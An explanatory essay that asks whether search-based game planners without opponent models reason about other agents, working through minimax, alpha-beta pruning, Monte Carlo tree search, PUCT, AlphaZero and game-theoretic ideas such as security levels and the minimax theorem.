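# Do search-based planners without opponent models reason about other agents?

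## What it could mean to reason about another agent

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses moves by looking ahead. It works through its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those replies and so on, then plays the move that comes out best. A game tree is the branching record of every sequence of moves that can follow from a position. A planner is a program that chooses an action by working out the consequences of its options. IBM's Deep Blue, a planner of this kind, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By 2015, according to *Giraffe*, a thesis on a self-taught engine (Lai, 2015), even the best humans had no realistic chance against an engine running on a smartphone.

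A search-based chess engine examines the replies its opponent could make, but it usually has no information about the opponent. Given the same position and the same time on the clock, it will choose the same move, apart from small differences between runs, whether it faces a child, a grandmaster or a program that picks legal moves at random. People who agree about how the engine works disagree about whether this is reasoning about another agent.

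The indifference is a design choice. Lai gives the example of two candidate moves, A and B, where A leads to a better position unless the opponent finds an extremely complicated reply. The engine has found that reply, but a weak player would probably miss it, so A is the better bet against a weak player. Counting on mistakes is risky, though, so the designers of almost all engines have the program assume that the opponent will always play the move the program itself would choose in its place. Neural networks have not changed this approach much. The makers of Stockfish, a leading engine, gave it a neural network as its evaluation function (which estimates how good a position is without searching further) but kept the traditional search. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes the search algorithms underneath modern engines as largely unchanged.

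Chess programs of the 1970s adjusted to their opponents in one crude way. *Opponent Modelling and Commercial Games*, by van den Herik, Donkers and Spronck, describes their "contempt factor", which led them to accept a draw against a stronger opponent even when slightly ahead, and to decline one against a weaker opponent even when behind. That one fact about the opponent's strength is enough to make a program treat the child and the grandmaster differently. The strength settings on the website Lichess, by contrast, contain nothing about the player who chooses them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains that the site offers eight strengths of computer opponent, each an engine made weaker by a different limit on search depth.

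### The vocabulary of games

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one agent's best action depends on expectations about what other agents will do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. The agents are called players, such as White and Black in chess. A move is a single choice, such as pushing a pawn. A strategy is a rule for choosing moves in every situation that could arise. For noughts and crosses, it could be a chart that gives a move for each possible position. Players may move in turn, as in chess, or at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

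In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If a win at chess counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the two players' results always add up to zero. Trading a bicycle for a guitar is not zero-sum if both people end up happier. Chess is also a game of perfect information, because both players can see the whole board and every move so far. Poker has hidden information, because players cannot see each other's cards.

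A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always throws rock. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each shape equally likely.

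In rock-paper-scissors, a player needs to know something about the opponent to play a best response, but not to play the equilibrium strategy, which picks each throw with equal probability. Suppose the opponent throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Always throwing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +1/4 a round. The equilibrium strategy averages 0 against this opponent and every other. Van den Herik and colleagues note that in tournaments between programs, a random player finishes in the middle of the rankings, while strong entries such as Iocaine Powder try to predict their opponents and stay unpredictable themselves.

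It is a separate question whether someone who plays an equilibrium strategy thereby holds beliefs about the other player. Game theorists address it in a branch called epistemic game theory, which *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2025) describes as the study of how assumptions about players' beliefs and rationality influence their choices.

### Allowing for moves, predicting them, and modelling a mind

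"Reasoning about another agent" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement over chess engines comes from running them together.

*Allowing for moves* means that the calculation includes the actions another agent could take. It requires a list of the actions the rules permit, but no estimate of how likely each one is.

*Predicting moves* means assigning probabilities to the agent's possible moves, without explaining why it would choose them. In rock-paper-scissors, a table of how often a player has thrown each option is enough to do this.

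*Modelling beliefs* means representing what the agent takes to be true, including where it is mistaken. It is usually combined with modelling wants, since a belief explains an action only together with something the agent wants. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour.

A parked ice cream van shows how the three differ. In Britain, *The Official Highway Code* warns that children near such vans "are more interested in ice cream than traffic" and may run into the road. Anna slows down because a child could step out, and she would slow down as much for any pedestrian that close to the kerb. Ben drives the street every day and has noticed that children often run out there after school but almost never in the morning, so he slows down in the afternoon without knowing why they do.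 Carla sees a boy with a coin in his hand, works out that he wants an ice cream and has not noticed her car, and sounds her horn. If the boy then meets her eye, Carla has a reason to relax that Anna and Ben lack, because their reasoning doesn't refer to what the boy knows.

The official page *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)* adds a case in which the pedestrian has a false belief: children and older people may misjudge a car's speed and step out in front of it. Carla's horn would do little to help a pedestrian who has seen the car but thinks it is slow. To choose the right action, she has to know what the pedestrian wrongly believes, not just that a mistake is likely.

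The same split appears in noughts and crosses, which is small enough to work out by hand. Perfect play leads to a draw from any opening, so a planner that only allows for replies scores corner and centre openings equally, at 0. But after a corner opening, only one of the eight replies, the centre, keeps the draw, while after a centre opening, any of the four corners does. An opponent who picks squares at random will therefore make a mistake seven times in eight after a corner opening and four times in eight after a centre opening. A planner that predicts random moves from this opponent should open in the corner. Someone who knows that the opponent believes the centre is the best square should open there instead, because the opponent is likely to answer a corner opening by taking the centre, the only reply that draws.

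Modelling beliefs can also take a mathematical form. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, translate an agent's goal into its payoffs and its intention into its strategy. A belief becomes private information from which the agent infers the intentions of others, and it concerns how deeply those others reason. A level-0 player acts at random or by some simple rule. A level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, and each higher level responds to those below it. The modelling agent starts from a guess at the average level, a/b, where a and b are numbers that fix how strongly it holds the guess. After m rounds in which the opponent has played at levels k₁ to kₘ, the estimate becomes

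(a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m).

With a and b both at 2, the estimate starts at 1 and rises to 9/5 (1.8) after three rounds at levels 2, 2 and 3. Zhu and colleagues present no experiments. Every agent in their framework sees the true state of the world, so agents can be wrong only about one another. The framework therefore does not cover Carla's reasoning when she works out that the boy has not seen her car.

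### What counts as an opponent model

An opponent model is a description of a particular other player that a planner uses to predict that player's moves, and that could differ from one player to another. Not everyone imposes the last condition. Van den Herik and colleagues count any abstracted description of a player or of a player's behaviour as an opponent model, even if it never changes or is only implicit in the program's strategy. Under so broad a definition, the assumption that the opponent never errs might already qualify, which would resolve the puzzle about the chess engine by definition alone.

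One recent chess program has an obvious place for such a description. *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (2024) distinguishes the true opponent, which is the human or engine being played, from a "nominal opponent", which is a second engine that supplies the expected reply to each move during planning. Ordinary engines have no comparable component. A competent engine is a reasonable choice of nominal opponent when the user knows nothing about the true one, but the user can change it from game to game to suit whoever is playing.

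Whether a separate description of the opponent is worth having depends partly on how good the planner's own estimates are. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that minimax, the search rule in which a player expects the reply that is worst for it, assumes an opponent with the same knowledge as the player. The book calls this appropriate for perfect play. Once the values in the tree are only estimates, it may be reasonable to suppose that the opponent plays in a different style. The noughts and crosses example suggests that a separate description could help even when every value is exact, because minimax guarantees a result but doesn't look for the move most likely to beat the opponent.

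### How the field sorts its methods

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) is the most complete survey of programs that model other agents, whether or not those agents are opponents. It defines a model as a function that takes some part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent. The prediction may be the probability of the agent's next action, or its goal, plan or type of behaviour. The survey sorts the methods into seven families. The last column below roughly matches those families to the three senses, which the survey itself does not do.

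| Family | What the model returns | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Probabilities of actions, learned from past actions | Predicting moves |
| Type-based reasoning | Probabilities of actions, from weighing several known types against what the agent does | Predicting moves |
| Classification | A label such as "aggressive", or a quantity such as the time of an action | Predicting, though often traits rather than moves |
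| Plan recognition | The agent's goal and, less precisely, its coming actions | Modelling wants |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action, from simulating what the agent believes about others | Modelling beliefs |
| Graphical models | Probabilities of actions, from a diagram of the agent's decision and preferences | Modelling beliefs and wants |
| Group modelling | The joint actions, goals or plans of a team | Predicting moves or modelling wants |

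No family in the survey consists only of allowing for another agent's possible moves. Minimax still appears several times, in different roles. In the introduction, Albrecht and Stone contrast it with opponent modelling. Minimax players optimise against a "worst-case, foolproof opponent", and research on opponent models grew when people saw that real players have weaknesses that minimax doesn't exploit. Later, the survey presents minimax as a fallback for an agent whose models of the other agent keep failing or would be dangerous to rely on.

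But under recursive reasoning, the survey includes minimax in the family. In 1996, Carmel and Markovitch devised a search that uses the agent's own evaluation function, the one it believes the opponent uses, the one it believes the opponent attributes to it, and so on. Minimax is the special case in which the opponent's function is the negative of the agent's own. Both placements are defensible, because minimax is mathematically a special case of this search, but the function it assigns to the opponent stays the same whoever the opponent is.

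*Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020) lists six kinds of opponent model and puts minimax under "own policy", where the planner assumes the other agent uses the planner's own algorithm. Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the game tree by repeatedly simulating lines of play, is in the same category. Theory of mind is a separate category, for methods that assume the other agent is modelling us in turn. The classification therefore treats minimax as having an opponent model but not a theory of mind.

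### Three views and how to test them

One view is that a planner without an opponent model does not reason about other agents, because it only searches over moves and outcomes fixed by the rules, and other agents appear in that search only as the makers of some of the moves. A second view is that the planner's assumed opponent, who wants to win and never makes mistakes, is already a model of an agent, though it is the same for every opponent. A third view is that a planner reasons about other agents if treating it as doing so reliably predicts its behavior, regardless of how it works inside.

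Chess between strong players does little to help us choose between these views, because the assumed opponent and the real one are nearly the same. Opponents who differ from the assumed one, such as the child and the random mover, show what a planner loses by having no description of them. Games with hidden information add another difficulty. A poker player's bet depends on cards the others cannot see, so a planner may have to represent what that player knows to interpret the bet. The worst-case assumption is hardest to defend when the other agent is a partner, who gains when the planner gains, so the planner needs another basis for predicting the partner's replies.

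## How minimax and Monte Carlo tree search choose a move

Minimax gives every position in the game tree a value by working backwards from the positions where the look-ahead stops. Programmers call the positions nodes, and the ones at the end leaves. The values below are from the planner's side, so a high number is good for the planner and bad for the opponent. Three rules fix the value V(s) of a position s:

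- If s is a leaf, V(s) is the score of that leaf.
- If it is the planner's turn, V(s) is the largest value among the positions the planner can move to.
- If it is the opponent's turn, V(s) is the smallest value among the positions the opponent can move to.

The definition is recursive. To value the current position, the planner needs the values of the positions one move later, which depend on the values of the positions after those, and so on down to the leaves.

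Suppose the planner can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Planner's move | Replies lead to | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 or 2 | 2 |
| B | 10 or −1 | −1 |

After A, the smaller of the two results is 2, so A is worth 2. After B, the smaller result is −1, so B is worth −1. The planner plays A because 2 is larger than −1. The minimax value of the tree is therefore 2, and the planner gets at least 2 by playing A, whatever the opponent replies.

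The 10 does not affect the choice. If it were 1,000, the planner would still play A. A planner that treated replies as random would play B, because B's two results average 4.5 and A's average only 2.5.

*Learning to Play* gives the whole procedure as a Python function of about fifteen lines. The opponent appears only in the lines for its turn, which start from a very large number, go through the legal replies and keep the lowest value.

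### Alpha-beta pruning

A planner can often find the minimax value without examining every leaf. Suppose it has computed that A is worth 2, and the first reply to B that it examines is worth −1. B's value is the smallest value among its replies, so it can't be higher than −1. Since A is worth more than that, the planner can drop B without examining the reply worth 10.

The planner would skip that reply even if a real opponent played it 99 times in 100, because the decision to skip it doesn't depend on how likely the reply is.

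The technique is called alpha-beta pruning, after two numbers the planner keeps as it searches. Alpha is the best result the planner can already secure, which is 2 once it has examined A. Beta is the lowest result the opponent can already secure, which becomes −1 once the planner has examined the first reply to B. As soon as beta is no higher than alpha, the planner skips the remaining replies at that node.

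The order in which the planner examines replies affects the amount of work but never the result. If it examines the reply worth 10 first, beta is 10, which is still above alpha, so it must also examine the reply worth −1. It then examines four leaves instead of three and still plays A.

On larger trees the saving is enormous. For a tree with w moves at every node and a depth of d moves, *Learning to Play* gives the smallest number of leaves that can establish the minimax value as

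w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 up and down to a whole number. With w and d both at 2, as in the example, this comes to 3. With ten moves at every node and a depth of six, it comes to 1,999, out of a million leaves. A program that gets close to this minimum can look about twice as far ahead in the same time. To do so it has to try the strongest moves first, and it usually finds out which moves those are likely to be by running a quick, shallow search before the deep one. According to *Learning to Play*, strong programs try the best move first at more than 90% of nodes.

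Pruning of this kind never changes the minimax value, but chess engines add shortcuts that can. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several that Stockfish used at the time. One relies on the assumption that passing the turn would be worse than making a move, which is true in most chess positions but not all. Another searches unpromising moves less deeply. An engine that uses these shortcuts can overlook a strong reply, so it chooses its move based on the worst case it has found, which may not be the actual worst case.

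### Depth limits and evaluation functions

Noughts and crosses has at most 362,880 sequences of moves, so a computer can search them all to the end. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁷ positions, and visiting each one would take 10³⁸ seconds at a billion positions a second. A chess planner therefore has to stop searching after a set number of moves, called the depth limit, and use an evaluation function to estimate who is winning.

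For decades, programmers wrote evaluation functions by hand, as weighted sums:

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s).

Each f measures one feature of the position, such as the balance of pieces, how freely the pieces can move, or the safety of the king, and each c is the weight given to that feature. If a pawn counts 100 and a queen 900, a side that is a queen ahead and two pawns behind scores 700 for its pieces.

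An estimate like this goes badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If the last move within the depth limit is the planner's queen taking a protected pawn, the evaluation function adds 100 for the pawn, but one move later the opponent takes the queen and the planner is down 800. Engines therefore extend the search through captures and checks until the position is quiet, and only then apply the evaluation function.

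Looking further ahead usually gives a better estimate, but minimax is less reliable when the scores at the leaves are inaccurate. It always picks the highest or lowest score, and an extreme score is more likely than a middling one to be wrong. Silver and colleagues point out that minimax therefore passes the largest errors up the tree to the current position.

A single evaluation function is enough for both players. In a zero-sum game, a position worth +700 to one side is worth −700 to the other, so the program only has to flip the sign. Many programs use this to merge the two rules for the players' turns into one. They record each value from the side of whoever is to move, and the rule becomes

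V(s) = the largest of −V(s′) over all positions s′ that one move can reach.

In the example, the opponent's results after A are −3 and −2. The larger is −2, so A is worth 2 to the planner. The opponent's results after B are −10 and 1. The larger is 1, so B is worth −1 to the planner. These values are the same as before, but now both players maximise, and the code no longer distinguishes between them.

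In minimax, the planner chooses the opponent's move itself. It lists the legal replies, scores the positions they lead to with its own evaluation function, and picks the reply that is worst for the planner. With a depth limit, the assumed opponent is slightly weaker than the planner, because a planner that looks six moves ahead bases the opponent's first reply on only the five moves that remain. A real opponent running the same program would start a new six-move search on its turn, and might find a better reply than the one the planner predicted.

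### Monte Carlo tree search

This approach worked poorly for Go. A Go position offers around 200 legal moves, compared with about 35 in the middle of a chess game, and nobody had found an evaluation function for Go that was both fast and reasonably accurate. *Learning to Play* dates the solution to 2006, when Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search. His program ran thousands of simulated lines of play, one after another, and used the results so far to decide where to look next, rather than searching every move to a fixed depth.

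Each simulation has four steps:

1. *Selection.* The planner starts at the current position and moves down the tree it has built so far. At each node it picks a move that has done well in earlier simulations, or one that it has hardly tried.
2. *Expansion.* When it comes to a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
3. *Evaluation.* It estimates how good the new position is.
4. *Backup.* It carries the estimate back up the path to the current position. Every node on the way adds one to its visit count and updates its average result.

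When time runs out, the planner usually plays the move with the most visits, because a move gets many visits only if it keeps doing well. Another move may have a higher average because of a few lucky simulations.

Early programs carried out the evaluation step by playing random moves for both sides until the game ended and recording who won. A single random game is a very poor guide to a position's value, but the average of many turned out to be useful. The selection rule, which favours good moves, chose the opponent's moves inside the tree, while both sides moved at random beyond its edge. Programmers later replaced the random moves with ones based on simple patterns from strong players' games.

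The selection rule has to divide the simulations between moves that look good and moves that might turn out to be good. UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006, adds a bonus for neglected moves to each move's win rate:

w/n + C√(ln N / n).

Here w is the number of wins after the move, n the number of times the planner has tried it, N the number of visits to the position, and C a constant that sets the size of the bonus. Suppose C is 1 and each of two moves has had one simulation, a win for one and a loss for the other. Their scores are 1.83 and 0.83, so the winning move gets the next simulation. The other move's bonus then grows slowly while it goes untried. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with enough simulations, the values in the tree converge to the minimax values.

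### The PUCT rule at both players' nodes

Programs with a neural network can do better than treat all untried moves alike, because the network can suggest which ones deserve attention. They mostly use a rule called PUCT. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, sets it out in the form used by AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind. At each node, the planner selects the move with the largest value of

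Q + c × P × √ΣN / (1 + N).

- Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through this move, from the side of the player who is choosing.
- N is the number of those simulations.
- ΣN is the same count added up over all the moves at the node.
- P is the probability that the network gives the move before any search.
- c is a constant that sets how much weight the second part of the formula has.

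The second part is large for a move to which the network assigns a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the move's visit count N rises, and grows slowly as the search visits other moves.

The node after move B in the example shows how this works for an opponent. These programs keep results between −1 and +1, so the example's scores must be divided by ten. The reply worth 10 to the planner is a blunder, with Q = −1 for the opponent, and the good reply has Q = 0.1. Suppose that c is 2 and that the network wrongly gives the blunder a P of 0.8 and the good reply only 0.2. If 9 of the first 100 visits went to the blunder, its score is −1 + 2 × 0.8 × 10/10 = 0.6. The good reply, with 91 visits, scores about 0.14, so the next simulation goes to the blunder, although it has turned out badly for the opponent every time. If 19 of the 100 visits had gone to the blunder,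 it would score −0.2 and the good reply about 0.15, so the good reply would get the next simulation.

The calculation is the same whichever player is to move. Joshi numbers the levels of the tree from the current position, starting at 0, so the planner moves at even levels and the opponent at odd levels. Standard PUCT applies one formula at every level and counts results from the perspective of the player to move. Silver and colleagues' program also uses one network for both players. They explain that the network always receives the board from the perspective of the player to move. To get the probabilities for the opponent's moves, the program switches the board to the opponent's perspective and runs the network again.

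### AlphaZero, self-play and current engines

The moves the network suggests for the opponent depend on the games it was trained on. The best-known way to produce these games is the self-play of AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for every move and a value v, its estimate of the final result. AlphaZero started with random parameters and was given no knowledge of chess except the rules.

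In training, the program played both sides of every game. Before each move it ran 800 simulations, and then it picked a move at random in proportion to the visit counts, so that the games would not all be alike. When a game ended, it recorded the result z as +1, 0 or −1 and adjusted the network's settings θ to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner was far off. In the second term, π is each move's share of the search's visits, and the sum over all moves penalises the network when its probabilities differ from those shares. The last term keeps the settings from growing too large, and the constant k controls how strongly. For instance, if the network gave a move a probability of 50% and the search then gave it 600 of the 800 visits, training pushes the probability towards 75%. The next search starts from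 better probabilities and produces better visit counts, which further improve the network.

AlphaZero trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised processors, playing 44 million games of chess. Silver and colleagues then matched it against Stockfish 8 over 100 games, and AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and used its network to select which ones.

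AlphaZero played both sides in all of those 44 million games, so the network's probabilities for the opponent's moves are an estimate of what AlphaZero itself would play after a search. The network's input for chess is 119 grids of numbers, which cover the pieces in the last eight positions, repeated positions, castling rights, whose turn it is, the number of moves played and the number of moves without progress. None of the grids describes the opponent. A network could in principle pick up signs of a weak player from the opponent's latest moves, which the last eight positions contain, but AlphaZero's training games never included an outside player.

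Chess engines still use both kinds of search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, uses Monte Carlo tree search with PUCT. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, uses alpha-beta search, and its developers say it consistently takes first place in engine championships. They also say version 18 could already search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware.

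In version 16.1, the Stockfish developers removed the last of their hand-written evaluation function, so the neural network now does all of the evaluation. They trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions scored with a strong Leela network. Stockfish, which assumes the best reply at every turn, has thus learned to judge positions partly from a network built for Monte Carlo tree search.

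### What averaging does when visits are few

Minimax and Monte Carlo tree search differ most in how they combine the results of the opponent's replies. If one reply is worth 10 to the planner and another is worth −1, minimax discards the 10 as soon as it finds the −1. Monte Carlo tree search averages the results of its simulations, including every one that went through the reply worth 10.

Some made-up visit counts show the effect. Suppose move B has had 100 visits, and 30 of them went to the reply worth 10. B's average is then

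(30 × 10 + 70 × (−1)) / 100 = 2.3.

This is higher than 2, which is what A is worth against the best reply. Now suppose the search continues to 1,000 visits, of which 60 went to the reply worth 10. The average falls to

(60 × 10 + 940 × (−1)) / 1,000 = −0.34,

and B is clearly worse than A, whose average can't drop below 2. With still more simulations, B's average approaches −1, the value that minimax gave it from the start.

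An average of 2.3 is what B would be worth against an opponent who plays the reply worth 10 in 30% of games. At 1,000 visits, the implied rate of that mistake falls to 6%. Averaging therefore amounts to assuming an error-prone opponent when visits are few and a stronger one as the search continues. B's average stays above 2 as long as more than 3/11 of its visits, or about 27%, go to the mistake. If the real opponent made the mistake that often, B would be the better move. But the 30% depends on the network's first guess, the size of the exploration bonus and the time available, and is not an estimate of how anyone plays.

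The search also averages at the planner's own nodes. There the average includes poor moves that the search tried and abandoned, which makes the position look worse than it is. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) notes, crediting Coulom, that the average underestimates the best achievable value, while the maximum tends to overestimate it, especially where chance plays a part. The paper proposes a kind of mean that a single adjustable number can place anywhere between the two. At the opponent's nodes, the average underestimates what the opponent can achieve and so overestimates the planner's prospects, which is why B shows 2.3 when it is really worth −1.

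An average that starts out wrong is slow to recover. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) gives the update after each simulation as

Q ← Q + (R − Q)/n,

where R is the new result and n the number of visits, including the latest. With B at 2.3 after 100 visits, another result of −1 lowers the average by only about 0.03. Even if every later simulation found the correct reply, B would need 230 more to get down to 0 and 3,200 more to get down to −0.9. The paper adds that the problem is worse with two players. A search for a single agent can settle on one of several good moves, but in a game the search keeps switching the opponent's reply in case another is stronger, and so it never settles on one line.

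Programmers have tried to get the best of both methods. Coulom's original program switched from the average to the maximum once a node had enough visits. Lanctot, Winands and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups*, keep two numbers for each move, the average result and a minimax value based on an evaluation function, and guide the search by a mixture:

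(1 − α) × average + α × minimax value.

With α at 0.4, B's score after 100 visits would be 0.6 × 2.3 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.98, and the planner would no longer prefer it to A. They tested the idea in Breakthrough, a board game won by the first player to get a piece to the far side. The game is hard for Monte Carlo tree search because it is full of traps, moves like B that look promising until the opponent finds the right answer. In one test of 1,000 games, a program with α at 0.4 beat the same program without the mixture 82.3% of the time. Since the two programs were otherwise identical, the test is better evidence of how the mixture performs against opponents who find the right answer than against those who miss it.

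Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging works well in AlphaZero partly because errors in the neural network's estimates, some too high and some too low, tend to cancel out over a large number of positions, whereas minimax would pass the largest errors up the tree.

In queen-odds chess, the stronger side starts without its queen, so it needs its opponent to make mistakes. Joshi measured how the number of positions searched per move affected a standard PUCT engine's win rate in such games against a fixed opponent. The engine won 23.43% of games with 100 positions per move, 35.25% with 800, and only 25.40% with 20,000. More search improves the engine's own moves, but it also makes the engine assume an opponent closer to perfect play, and beyond some point the harm seems to outweigh the benefit. Joshi's remedy is to freeze the opponent's mix of replies early in the search, so that only the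 engine's own moves keep improving.

In Monte Carlo tree search, the planner chooses the opponent's moves using its own selection rule and network, applied to the board from the opponent's perspective. How often this simulated opponent errs depends on how long the search has run, not on who the real opponent is.

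## The view that worst-case search involves no reasoning about the opponent

People who deny that the planner reasons about its opponent think minimax works through the opponent's replies to find the worst case, not to predict what the opponent will do. On this view, the search is like an engineer's check that a bridge will hold with the heaviest permitted lorry in every lane. The engineer isn't predicting that traffic. She checks the heaviest load because a bridge that can hold it will also hold any lighter traffic.

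### The security level

Let g(x, y) be the planner's payoff when the planner uses strategy x and the opponent uses strategy y. Every x has a worst case, which is the smallest payoff that any y can produce. The planner's security level is the best of these worst cases:

security level = max over x of [ min over y of g(x, y) ].

In the earlier example, move A led to 3 or 2 and move B to 10 or −1, so the security level was 2. When the players take turns and can see everything, minimax computes this number if it searches to the end of the game. Sturtevant and Bowling (2006) point out in *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* that minimax with a perfect evaluation function guarantees the planner a minimum score against any opponent.

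A guarantees the planner at least 2 because 2 is the minimum result over all the opponent's replies. The planner might be able to predict the reply from facts about the opponent, but no reply gives a result below 2. Even if the opponent is drunk or trying to lose, the planner gets 2 or 3.

The formula contains only the planner's own payoffs, so it also leaves out what the opponent wants. In a zero-sum game, it is natural to read the minimum as the opponent's choice, because the planner's worst result is the opponent's best. But A still secures 2 if the opponent doesn't care about winning and plays whatever makes the prettiest pattern, even though the planner has then misjudged what the opponent wants.

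### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

Chess players see each other's moves before they reply. When both players move at once, each has a reason to guess the other's move, and psychology seems hard to avoid. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. The planner wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ.

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
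|---|---|---|
| Planner shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Planner shows tails | −1 | +1 |

A planner that settles on either heads or tails could lose 1, so its security level is −1. If the opponent had to settle on a side and the planner found out which, the planner would win 1. Knowing the other player's choice therefore raises the payoff the planner can guarantee from −1 to +1.

The planner can close the gap by choosing at random. If it shows heads with probability p, its average result is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 when the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2p when the opponent shows tails. One of these is negative unless p is 1/2, when both are 0, so tossing the coin raises the security level from −1 to 0. The opponent can also hold the planner to an average of 0 by tossing its own coin.

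The mathematician von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that the gap closes in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. Let p and q now stand for the probabilities with which the two players choose among their strategies, and h(p, q) for the planner's average payoff. The minimax theorem states that

max over p of [ min over q of h(p, q) ] = min over q of [ max over p of h(p, q) ].

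The left side is the most the planner can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold it to. Because the two are equal, the game has a single value. The planner can guarantee at least that value, and the opponent can keep the planner from getting more, without either knowing anything about the other.

The probabilities are not always equal. Suppose the planner wins 3 points for a match on heads, wins 1 for a match on tails, and loses 2 for a mismatch. If it plays heads with probability p, its average is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against heads and −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p against tails. The two are equal when p is 3/8. The planner then loses an average of 1/8 of a point per round whichever side the opponent shows, and it can't guarantee a better average. It can calculate this p from the payoffs alone, without guessing which side this opponent prefers.

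Leonard (2006), in *From Chess to Catastrophe*, describes how psychology was dropped from the theory. Von Neumann imagined a player who draws a strategy from an urn. Since even the player doesn't know which strategy will come out, the opponent has nothing to discover, and von Neumann concluded that it makes no difference which of the two is the better psychologist. The French mathematician Émile Borel, who had worked on such games earlier, disagreed. He thought that a player of real games has to work out which probabilities the opponent is using, and that mathematicians could advise players to vary their play only when they had no psychological information. His point holds when the opponent is predictable, as the rock-paper-scissors example showed. But his objection is to playing at random, and it assumes that a player who does so ignores the opponent's psychology.

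In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) describes a zero-sum game with a minimax solution as "a completely unilateral affair". A player doesn't need to know who the opponent is, or even whether there is one. In chess, he writes, it doesn't matter what the players know about each other, whether they share a language, or how an earlier game between them went. If such a detail did help one player, the other would have a reason to cancel its influence, and could do so with a minimax strategy. In another of Schelling's examples, Sherlock Holmes is on a train and wants to get off at a station where his enemy Moriarty isn't waiting. If Holmes tosses a coin to choose between two stations, Moriarty will guess right only half the time, however well he understands Holmes.

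### Parametric and strategic choice

Philosophers of rational choice make the same point more generally when they distinguish parametric from strategic choices. In a parametric choice, the chooser treats everything else as given, as when someone picks a coat to suit the weather. In a strategic choice, the best action depends on what the chooser expects others to do, and their best actions depend on what they expect of the chooser. Two shopkeepers face a strategic choice when they set their prices on the same morning and each tries to undercut the other.

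In a strategic situation, each player's best choice can depend on what the other will choose, and Leonard reports that von Neumann saw this circularity as the central difficulty of games. The security level removes it. The planner works out the worst case of each strategy and then picks the strategy whose worst case is best. In the example with A and B, the worst cases are 2 and −1, and picking 2 is as parametric as picking a coat. Minimax is therefore a parametric way of choosing in a strategic situation.

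A choice is strategic because it depends on expectations, and no step of minimax refers to what the opponent expects. The reply in the game tree does change with the planner's move, which might suggest that the planner isn't treating its surroundings as given, but a vending machine also responds differently to different buttons. In a footnote on games of coordination, Schelling adds that adapting "parametrically" to other people requires being able to observe their behaviour without having to conjecture it. Chess meets this condition because the planner sees each move before it has to answer. Matching pennies doesn't, but tossing the coin makes conjecture unnecessary, since the planner's average payoff is then the same whatever the opponent shows.

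In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Elster argues that only humans can behave strategically. If behaving strategically just meant allowing for another player's replies, every chess program would be a counterexample. His claim is plausible only if strategic behaviour is defined more narrowly, as making choices that depend on what others expect, and minimax isn't strategic in that sense.

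### Games against nature

The same calculation works when there is no opponent. Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella and doesn't know if it will rain. Carrying it scores −1 in any weather, and getting wet scores −5. The worst case is −1 with the umbrella and −5 without it, so carrying it is the better choice by this measure. A programmer could get this answer by running the minimax code from a board game with the weather in the opponent's place, but nobody would conclude that the program had reasoned about what the weather believes.

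*From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) reports that the statistician Leonard Savage used the umbrella to explain the work of Abraham Wald, who had built a theory of statistics on such decisions. In Wald's theory, a statistician chooses a procedure without knowing the true state of the world, and a loss function measures how bad each decision is in each possible state. If the statistician has no probabilities for the states, Wald suggests using the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. This has the same form as a zero-sum game in which nature picks the state, and Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, applied theorems about two-player games to statistical problems. Giocoli quotes him as conceding that nature can hardly be said to want to maximise the risk, though it may be reasonable to behave as if it did.

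Engineers use similar reasoning in robust control. For example, they design an autopilot to keep an aircraft stable under the worst gusts within stated limits. The gusts take the opponent's place in the mathematics, but the engineers do not attribute a plan to the wind.

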